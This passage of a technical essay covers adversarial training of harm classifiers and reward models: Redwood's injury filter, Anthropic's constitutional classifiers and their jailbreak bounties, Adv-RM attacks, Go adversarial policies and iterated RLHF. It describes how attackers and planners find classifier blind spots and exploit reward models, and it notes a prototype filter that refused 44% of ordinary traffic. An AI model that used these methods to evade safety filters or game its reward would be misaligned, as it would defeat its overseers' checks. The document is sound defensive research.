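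A planner that minimizes ĉ + ku also favours plans for which u is too low, just as a longer search may have found the round-trip check's errors. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard with the reward and penalty together reached 18.5% before falling to 11.0% with 512 answers. The penalty slowed the decline caused by more search but didn't stop it.

The Bayesian bound avoids this problem only if the posteriors are exact. For any realistic set of theories, engineers would have to approximate them, probably with a neural network. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists this among its open problems and asks how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

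## Harm classifiers trained on adversarial examples

Penalizing uncertain plans leaves the harm predictor's errors in place, whereas adversarial training is meant to remove them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt by Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, to do this for a classifier that filters harmful text. The researchers hoped to build a filter that would almost never let a harmful sentence through.

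### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood's system took three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce a new injury or reveal that an earlier one was worse than it had seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death. Ziegler and colleagues used injuries to stand in for catastrophes that a future AI system might cause, because people without special training can recognize injuries.

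The team fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter language model on fan fiction to propose the sentences. A separate 304-million-parameter classifier estimated the probability that a sentence introduced an injury. The system used rejection sampling, drawing sentences until one scored below a threshold and returning that one. If none of 100 passed, it returned nothing.

A stricter threshold lets fewer injuries through but may make the stories worse, so the team asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences. A 50% preference rate for the filtered sentences would mean no loss of quality. The team chose the lowest threshold that kept the lower bound of the rate's 95% confidence interval above 48%. With the resulting thresholds, a sentence passed only if its predicted probability of injury was below about 0.2%.

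The classifiers then rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers still preferred the filtered text about 49% of the time. Ziegler agreed in a podcast interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), that this was partly because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. A delivery robot with only two or three good routes would probably lose more from such a cautious filter.

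### Three sources of adversarial examples

The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt and the sentence that followed it. The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds, and people labelled the new examples from each round.

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand. They could see the classifier's score and submit a snippet once the score fell below 5%, provided they still considered the snippet injurious. This produced 1,492 training examples. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets. The team kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, which added 12,514 examples. Only 21% of these were injurious, presumably because paraphrasing had often removed the injury.

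In the third round, contractors started from an injurious snippet and edited it with a rewriting tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much they would lower the score. The contractor had to choose replacements that kept the injury in the text. This round added 4,904 examples.

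After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the examples so far. It removed an equal number of ordinary snippets each time, so any improvement would come from the kind of data rather than the amount.

The team also tried to train a language model to write the attacks. They had no automatic way to check snippets for injuries, so they rewarded the model for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. The model often wrote harmless snippets that one classifier wrongly flagged, and its output became repetitive.

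### Few failures on ordinary stories

Ziegler and colleagues tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 (2.4%) were injurious. The last column of the table gives estimates of how often the filtered system would return an injurious sentence, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Training data | Threshold | Injuries missed | Failure rate of the filtered system |
|---|---|---|---|
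| Ordinary snippets only | 0.174% | 2 | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) |
| Manual attacks added | 0.208% | 3 | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) |
| Paraphrases added | 0.174% | 2 | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) |
| Tool-assisted attacks added | 0.180% | 2 | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) |

The failure rate isn't just the share of accepted snippets that were injurious. A prompt from the middle of a battle may need 20 draws before a sentence passes, and each draw gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. The team therefore gave each prompt x the weight

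w(x) = 1 / P(a sentence for x passes)

and divided the total weight of the missed injuries by the total weight of all accepted snippets. A prompt for which 5% of sentences pass counts 20 times as much as one for which they all pass.

The filter reduced the rate of injurious sentences from 2.4% to 0.003% before any adversarial training, so ordinary training and a strict threshold produced nearly all of the improvement. Adversarial training lowered the estimate to 0.002%, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. Together, the four classifiers missed only four different snippets, and the researchers considered just one of these clearly injurious.

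### Attacks that take twice as long

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. The table shows the average number of minutes contractors needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Contractors found failures at about half the earlier rate. The final classifier caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions, and the examples that fooled it also fooled those versions nearly as often. Adversarial training therefore seems to have fixed some errors without introducing many new ones.

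The remaining failures may also have been milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten examples for each classifier on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which classifier each example had fooled. The average fell from 6.0 for the baseline to 4.6 for the final classifier, but with so few examples this could be chance.

The attacks also show that deliberately looking for failures is much cheaper than waiting for them. In its original announcement, Redwood Research estimated that finding one failure of the baseline classifier by random sampling would take 30,000 labelled examples and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Most of this saving came from having a person search for failures, since contractors without the tool needed only 20 minutes to find one.

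### Redwood's reassessment

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research took a less favourable view of its results and regretted the positive tone of its announcement. A follow-up check had found that the classifier fitted the adversarial examples badly. At a threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although people had labelled most of the rewrites in its training data as injurious. Training may have raised the scores of such examples just enough to cross a threshold of 0.2%, without teaching the model to recognize the injuries.

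The classifier also still made blatant errors. A researcher using the rewriting tool took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned the passage a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass at any of the thresholds.

Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. If so, the classifier would flag more text that looked like those attacks without getting better at detecting injuries elsewhere. The doubled attack times don't rule this out, because the same contractors used the same tool in training and in the final test. A planner would probably find failures that lack those signs.

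Even so, the team thought its own choices could explain the weak results, so it didn't regard the project as clear evidence that adversarial training fails. The classifier was small and trained on few adversarial examples. The team told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the training data included few blatant injuries of the kind the classifier later missed. Contractors also reused a handful of tactics, which kept working because the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples.

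The task also made failures hard to interpret. The definition of injury was so broad that many test cases were ambiguous, and a small model could miss an injury because it didn't understand the story. Ziegler told Filan that he would have preferred to train the classifier on a wide definition and test it on a narrower one, which would have left a safety margin. Redwood Research also proposed collecting attacks in many small batches and retraining after each one. Contractors would then have had to find new tactics, and eventually to write examples that looked like ordinary stories.

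A reader of the announcement objected that the team had only doubled the effort needed for an attack, when a useful method might have to raise it by several orders of magnitude. Ziegler replied that he had also hoped for more, but that 4,900 examples weren't many for a model of that size. He expected larger models to learn more from each example.

### From a story filter to a planner

Redwood's filtered system did hardly any searching, since it returned the first sentence that passed the classifiers. They rejected 50 to 60% of the proposed sentences, so the system needed only 2 to 2.5 draws on average. The team chose between classifiers by comparing them at thresholds that limited the KL divergence from the unfiltered generator to 0.5, which is equivalent to picking at random from 61% of the proposals.

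The failure rate of 0.003% therefore measures the share of accepted sentences that are injurious when no search selects among them. If the rate were the same for every prompt, there would be a 26% chance of at least one injurious sentence among 10,000 accepted ones, and a 95% chance among 100,000. If injuries made sentences more exciting, a planner that returned the most exciting accepted sentence would tend to pick an injurious one whenever there was one to pick.

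The contractors are a better model of a strong search. With the rewriting tool, they made a series of small changes that lowered the classifier's score, much as a planner improves a plan step by step. But they were trying to keep the injury in the text, while a planner keeps a harm only if it increases reward. The contractors could also write sentences that the generator would almost never produce. Their successes prove that the classifier underrated some harmful sentences, but not that a planner would reach those sentences or prefer them to safe ones.

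Doubling the attack time may also offer little protection against a machine. If a planner's chance of finding a failure grew in proportion to its computing power, doubling that power would cancel the benefit. We can't infer from human attack times whether the chance grows that way.

The most direct test would have been to train the generator to get past the classifier. Redwood Research decided that filtering was enough, since training the generator would mainly reduce the need for repeated sampling. It also argued that an adversarial generator shouldn't work if it started from the same pretrained model as the classifier, because a generator that reliably produced injuries would have to distinguish them from non-injuries, and the classifier could have learned the same distinction. Filan objected that the generator would also learn from the human labels it received during training, and Ziegler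 agreed that Redwood's argument was somewhat overstated.

Even if the argument holds, it would offer little protection against a planner, because a planner doesn't need to know which plans are harmful to select ones the predictor misjudges.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has since applied adversarial training to much larger classifiers that protect its Claude chatbots. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get a chatbot to answer nearly all harmful questions in some field. The paper focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

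The training data come from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates questions and answers for each kind, and the developers add variety by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques. They also give a model descriptions of those techniques and ask it for new attacks. They then train one classifier to detect harmful questions and another to detect harmful answers. The answer classifier updates its score as the chatbot writes, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

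For the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype they tested also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

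Many of the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading. A language model compared each answer with a list of expected details, and Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. The grader was also a learned predictor, and people whose pay depended on its scores found its errors.

An improved version was far more practical. It blocked over 95% of a held-out set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and used 23.7% more compute. Both blocking rates come from automated tests, though, so the prototype's record against human attackers doesn't apply to the improved version.

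At a fixed rate of false refusals, detection generally improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of varying the examples. The results support Redwood's view that a small model and a small dataset had held its project back. They don't show how much of the benefit came from adversarial examples rather than from more data in general.

### Fewer refusals at lower cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of these filters. One used separate classifiers for questions and answers, as before. Another used a single classifier that judges each answer together with its question. A third screened all traffic with a small classifier and passed suspicious exchanges to a larger one.

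The fourth replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations. The chatbot computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. Redwood had proposed a similar design in 2022, in which the classifier would be an extra output of the generator.

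In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
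| Small, then large classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

People have found universal jailbreaks for several versions of these classifiers. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the version with the probe produced one serious failure and no universal jailbreak.

The evidence is stronger for the savings in compute than for the gain in robustness. The version with the probe used less than a twentieth as much compute as the separate classifiers and refused fewer ordinary requests, with no sign of weaker protection. But if the failure rate had stayed at 19 per million, there would have been about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. The test questions and payments also changed between some of the versions.

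Cunningham and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. As with the ensembles in the previous section, a second predictor helps most when its mistakes differ from the first's.

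Google researchers studied a similar design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe decides the clear cases, and a more expensive language model judges those whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model, which raises the cost. The researchers tried to reduce both missed harms and false alarms, and their data included harmless requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

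All of these classifiers judge a chatbot's answers as it writes them, and most of the search comes from people trying different prompts. A planner could try many more plans than people try prompts. The sampling planners in Younger's experiments compared 393,216 action sequences at every step, about twice as many as all the attempts against the probe version. But human attempts are much more purposeful than sampled plans, so we can't convert a failure rate per human attempt into one per plan.

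Cunningham and colleagues suggest that using the classifier's signals directly when a chatbot chooses its words could strengthen the protection. It would also allow the search for words to select the classifier's errors, including ones that human attackers never found. Developers may therefore soon have more reason to measure the effect of a machine search.

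## Retraining the predictor on the plans that fooled it

Redwood Research relied mostly on people to find texts that its classifier misjudged. A planner's search finds the predictor's errors as a side effect, so engineers can use the planner as the attacker. They label the plans it chooses, retrain the predictor on them and search again.

The labels then go to plans the delivery robot would choose, such as the route through the loading yard, which a random sample might miss.

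### Three tests of a retrained predictor

Whether retraining has closed the gap between predicted and true harm depends on the search that engineers test it with. Let S_B(ĉ) be the plan that a search of strength B returns when it uses the predictor ĉ, and let ĉ′ be the retrained predictor. The gap is c(x) − ĉ′(x) in every test, but the plan x differs:

| Test | Plan x | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
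| Replay | S_B(ĉ) | Rescore the plans that fooled the old predictor |
| Fresh search | S_B(ĉ′) | Run an equally strong search on the new predictor |
| Stronger search | S_B′(ĉ′), with B′ > B | Run a harder search on the new predictor |

Suppose the retrained predictor predicts a risk of 0.18 for the loading yard, where the true risk is 0.20. The gap is only 0.02, so the predictor passes the replay test. A new search might then choose a route under a half-open barrier. The predicted risk of that route is 0.02, but its true risk is 0.25. Even if the engineers fix that error too, a search over 100 times as many routes might find another.

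The replay test can make a retrained predictor look much better than it is. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (Ikeda, 2025) studied a small network that reads eight bits of measurements from a quantum computer and predicts whether a logical error has occurred. Ikeda trained an attacker to flip bits until the network wrongly reported an error. It succeeded in 91.2% of test cases, usually with a single flip. After the network was trained on such examples, the same attacker succeeded in only 16.2%. But a new attacker, trained from scratch, found a different weak bit that accounted for most of its successes. The paper gives no overall success rate for the new attacker, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement holds against it.

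### Lowering the scores of optimized designs

An earlier method uses the search as an attacker but collects no new labels. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, wanted to design things such as proteins and robot bodies using only records of past experiments. Their model predicts how good a design is, so the dangerous errors are overestimates. During training, they repeatedly start from recorded designs and take 50 gradient steps towards higher predicted scores. The model f̂ then minimizes

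α [ average f̂ over optimized designs − average f̂ over recorded designs ] + ½ (average squared error on recorded designs)

This lowers the scores of whatever the search currently finds. For a harm predictor, the signs of the first term would flip, so training would raise the predicted harm of optimized plans. The conservative safety critics described earlier do much the same with the actions a policy prefers.

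Trabucco and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the network and the smoothness of the true scores, that a large enough α stops the model from overestimating optimized designs on average, though it may still overestimate individual designs. The proof covers new searches that take no more steps than those used in training, but not stronger searches. They limit their final search to the same 50 steps used in training.

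The conservative method beat the best recorded design on all seven design tasks, and on four of them it came within one standard deviation of the best result. For a four-legged robot's body, the best of 128 designs from an ordinary gradient search scored 0.29, although the records already contained one that scored 0.57. However, the ordinary search did slightly better than the conservative method on a DNA task, where its model was presumably more reliable. Without new labels, training can't distinguish an overrated design from a good but unusual one, so it lowers the scores of both.

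### Spending labels on the planner's own behaviour

Bakshi and Bose collected new labels in a test on the drawer task, using 500 labelled pairs in total. They trained a reward model on 250 ordinary pairs, let the MPPI planner search against it, and used the other 250 labels on clips of what the planner did. They then retrained the model and ran a hard search against it. The table gives the average true return and the number of runs in which the robot opened the drawer. The cautious ensemble uses the mean score of five reward models minus one standard deviation.

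| Labels | One reward model | Cautious ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary pairs | 504 (11 of 20) | 801 (10 of 10) |
| 250 ordinary, 250 from the planner | 834 (8 of 10) | 975 (10 of 10) |

This is a fresh-search test, because the planner searched against the retrained model. Return rose from 504, with a standard error of 74, to 834, which is a large increase compared with that error. The success counts are weaker evidence, because a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about 18% of the time if both methods had the same true success rate.

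Relabelling also worked better with pessimism than alone. Only the combination beat the cloned policy, which scored 898, and it did about as well as a single model with 2,000 ordinary labels. But a simulated labeller made the choices, and the test covered one round on one task. Bakshi and Bose think that on the drawer task the planner reached positions that the model overrated, while on the plate task it followed plans that the model no longer rated highly when it replanned. New labels correct overrated positions directly, but they might help less when the planner keeps switching plans.

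Retraining on the planner's own plans can also fail. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used a planner that adjusts its actions by following the world model's gradients. They ran the planner, used a simulator to find out where its actions really led, and retrained the model on the results. This did not improve the planner's performance.

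Another kind of adversarial training worked better. Agrawal and colleagues altered recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the model's prediction error, then trained the model on them. The gradient planner then matched or beat CEM on the simulated tasks in a tenth of the time. On one task where they plotted predicted cost against the actions, this training had made the surface much smoother, while retraining on the planner's own plans had hardly changed it. A gradient planner follows the slopes of that surface, which can remain misleading between plans even after the model is trained on correct labels for a few of them.

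### Four rounds with a language model

Developers of language models often run the loop by collecting new preferences on their latest model's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a large reward model chose the better answer in each pair, in place of human labellers. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these choices and used it to train a new policy.

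In the first round, the large model gave negative scores to policies whose KL divergence from the starting point exceeded about 200. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as each round's policy started from the original model. The gap between the small model's scores and the large model's shrank from round to round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every version of the loop the experimenters tried.

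Training the reward model on preferences from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice, because a policy that had exploited one reward model often failed to recover when trained on a better one.

The results also suggest why stronger searches remain a problem. In every round, the two models' scores matched best while the policy's answers resembled those the large model had just labelled. As the policy moved further from those answers, the two models' score distributions diverged again, although more slowly in later rounds.

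### Training an attacker to find overrated answers

Instead of waiting for an ordinary policy to exploit the reward model, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to look for errors. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. If an answer y scores higher on the target model R₁ than the average ordinary answer to the same prompt, the attacker earns

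R₁(y) − λR₂(y)

with λ between 8 and 12. It therefore looks for answers that the target rates well and the other model rates very badly. Answers below the target's average always earn less.

The attacker succeeded against three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed that the higher-scoring answer was worse in 79 to 100% of its attacks, depending on the model. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

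Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better and an attack marked as worse. They retrained a smaller reward model from scratch and trained a new attacker against it. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, so they stopped.

The attack's failure means the model passed a fresh-search test for this kind of attack. The model also held up better against an ordinary policy trained only to score well, which is closer to what a planner does. With the hardened model, such a policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps. Hardening mostly delayed the decline, since the best quality a policy reached rose only slightly in the simulated tests. The process took three times as much computing as standard training.

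### Hardening against several attacks at once

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one attack protects against others. They studied reward models and two kinds of search-engine model, retrievers and rerankers, which score how relevant a passage is to a query. For several of the attacks, training adds a penalty whenever an edited text outscores the original:

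max(0, score of edited text − score of original)²

The table shows how combining four kinds of adversarial training affects a reward model. In the first three attacks, a search edits a bad answer until it outscores a good one. Each search can try about 131,000 versions in 512 steps, and the average counts a failed attack as 512 edits. The last attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises.

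| Attack | Success before | Success after | Average edits before | Average edits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and word changes | 93% | 63% | 98 | 276 |
| Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95% | 65% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible swaps from a language model | 99% | 97% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% | – | – |

Hardening made every attack less successful, but a long search still usually succeeded. The plausible swaps worked almost as often as before, although they took more edits. Tamber and colleagues found that the models could look misleadingly robust when the search budget was smaller.

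They also trained chatbots on the original and hardened reward models. The chatbots trained on the hardened models drifted less from their starting point, and an AI judge preferred their answers by 46% to 43% with a weak KL penalty and by 46% to 40% with a stronger one. The judge's preference suggests that these chatbots avoided some exploitation, though the reduced drift alone could simply mean that the hardened models left less reward to gain. Hardening the models further reduced the drift again but did not significantly change the judge's preferences.

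### Nine rounds of Go

The longest test of the loop comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the attack on KataGo mentioned earlier, in which a weak opponent wins by exploiting a blunder. The main trick is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture it. Human experts can copy the trick, and a form of it still worked after KataGo's developer trained the program on examples of the attack.

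Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined that defence more closely. The original attacker never beat the program that had trained on ring positions, but further training, with 8% of the computing that the defence had used, raised the attacker's win rate to 92%. Another attacker won 91% of its games by exploiting a new weakness, in which the program needlessly gives away two stones.

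They then ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the program trained partly on games against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved program. The final program beat all the earlier attackers in almost every game, as long as it searched a little before each move. The next table shows how it did against newer attackers. Visits measure how much the program searches before a move.

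| Program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Latest in the loop | 65,536 | 42% |

Training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program. The program almost defeated this attacker by searching more, so the nine rounds helped. But the loop's latest attacker, which had trained for longer than its predecessors, won 42% of games even when the program searched very deeply.

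All the attackers from the loop used rings. Amateurs can learn to defend against such attacks and find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the program seems to have learned defences against particular versions. A different network architecture had the same weakness.

These results may not carry over to planners. Like Redwood's contractors, the attackers in Go were deliberately causing failures, which a planner doesn't do. On the other hand, Go has exact rules, so the experimenters always knew who had won. The labels on a planner's choices may be much less reliable.

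More recent results on language models are better for the defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games (2025)* describes training an attacker and a chatbot against each other, then testing the chatbot with three established attack methods that adapt to their target. Two of them write readable prompts, and training reduced their success rates from 45 and 49% to 7 and 10%. The third searches for effective strings of characters, and its success rate fell from 62 to 25%. The defence therefore carried over to new attacks, but least well to the character strings, because training had focused on readable prompts.

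### Would the loop eventually succeed?

If engineers kept repeating the loop, it might seem that the planner would have to run out of errors to exploit. That argument needs five premises:

1. The search finds every blind spot that the planner can reach.
2. The labels on the plans it finds are right.
3. The predictor can fit those labels.
4. Fixing one error doesn't create others.
5. The deployed planner never searches harder than the planner in the loop.

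If the predictor has finitely many blind spots and all five premises hold, each round of retraining removes at least one until there are none left that the planner can reach.

Using the deployed planner as the attacker lets engineers ignore errors that the planner would never reach. But testing can miss errors that appear only in unusual situations. If an error affects 1 delivery in 1,000, then 1,000 test searches have a 37% chance of missing it. Even 300 searches without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

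A search can also fail because it gets stuck in a poor strategy. In three of the nine rounds of Go, the new attacker did badly against the program it had trained on, but the final attacker later beat all three programs. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these programs had been no more robust and that their attackers had got stuck. The same could be true when Adv-RM's attack stops working. Adv-RM also looks for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses errors that they share.

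Adv-RM assumes that every attack it keeps is worse than an ordinary answer. Human judges mostly agreed. On one of the three reward models, they confirmed 83% of the attacks they judged, but the language model Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. If developers had used Llama to label these attacks, they would have missed most of the errors.

Ikeda's labels are questionable for a different reason. In the retraining data, a measurement with a flipped bit keeps the label "no error". But the quantum computer could also produce that flipped measurement itself, and "error" might then be the right prediction. This may partly explain why accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%.

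People may find the planner's plans especially hard to judge because the search makes them so similar. When Bakshi and Bose compared pairs of the planner's proposals, they called about 70% of the pairs ties. Some harm labels may also arrive too late. A collision is obvious at once, but it can take years to learn whether advice did damage.

**Fitting the labels.** Redwood's classifier still gave low scores to most of the rewrites it should have learned from, and the Go programs rarely won every game even against the fixed attackers they trained on. Larger models may help, since Wolf and colleagues got better results when they more than doubled the size of the small reward model. But in Adv-RM, adding examples beyond about 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another.

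Sometimes the predictor's inputs don't contain the information it needs. If the delivery robot's camera can't resolve a thin chain, the predictor can't tell a blocked entrance from an open one. Retraining can only raise the predicted risk of every entrance that looks like the loading yard's, so the robot will also avoid safe ones. That may be an acceptable tradeoff, but engineers should account for it when they evaluate the retraining loop.

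A weakness found after retraining may have been there before. In Go, attackers trained against later programs usually beat the earlier ones too, which suggests that the rounds of retraining mostly uncovered old weaknesses rather than creating new ones. Redwood found something similar with its classifier.

Some fixes make other errors worse. When Tamber and colleagues trained a reranker against inserted sentences, those attacks almost stopped working, but the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rose from 98 to 100%, and they needed fewer edits. Training against typing errors raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21 to 23%. These changes are small, and combining the kinds of training avoided most of them. Old errors can also return if engineers discard old data, which may be why Wolf and colleagues did better when they kept the labels from every round.

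Engineers can keep the search from getting stronger because they control the planner and can fix its number of samples. People who defend a system against outsiders lack this advantage. But engineers may not want to limit the search, since faster computers make longer searches practical, and they may be tempted to search harder when the predictor has just passed its tests.

A group of dangerous routes too rare to turn up in tests with 1,000 proposals may well turn up among 100,000. Engineers who upgrade a planner therefore need to repeat the fresh-search test at the new strength, even if the predictor hasn't changed.

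### Where relabelling has the best chance

The argument for the loop is much stronger when the planner has few plans to choose from. Ikeda's network takes eight bits as input, so it has only 256 possible inputs. Someone who knew the right answer for each could check them all without an attacker. A delivery robot that keeps to 200 mapped routes is nearly as easy to check, although parked vans and wet ground can make the same route safe one day and dangerous the next.

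It also helps if labels are reliable and easy to get. In Go, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences, which limited the number of rounds. A planner already runs a search, so finding candidate errors may take little extra computing, and labelling them would then take most of the effort. If a good simulator can supply the labels, engineers can run many rounds overnight. They could also simulate each chosen plan before the robot carries it out, which would catch some errors that retraining had missed.

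Engineers can also continue the loop after they deploy the robot. Suppose there are 50 blind spots and each harmful surprise lets the engineers fix one for good. The robot can then have at most 50 such surprises, however long it operates. Over a million deliveries, that is at most 1 in 20,000. A stronger search would make these surprises happen sooner but wouldn't add more, unless it reached blind spots that the old search could not. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that a Go program could keep updating while an opponent is still learning to exploit it.

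Retraining the predictor after a plan fools it works well if the harm it missed is minor, such as a scratched parcel. If the harm could be a pedestrian's death or instructions for a weapon, even one miss may be too many, and the engineers need to find the error in a simulator or have a person review the plan before anyone acts on it.
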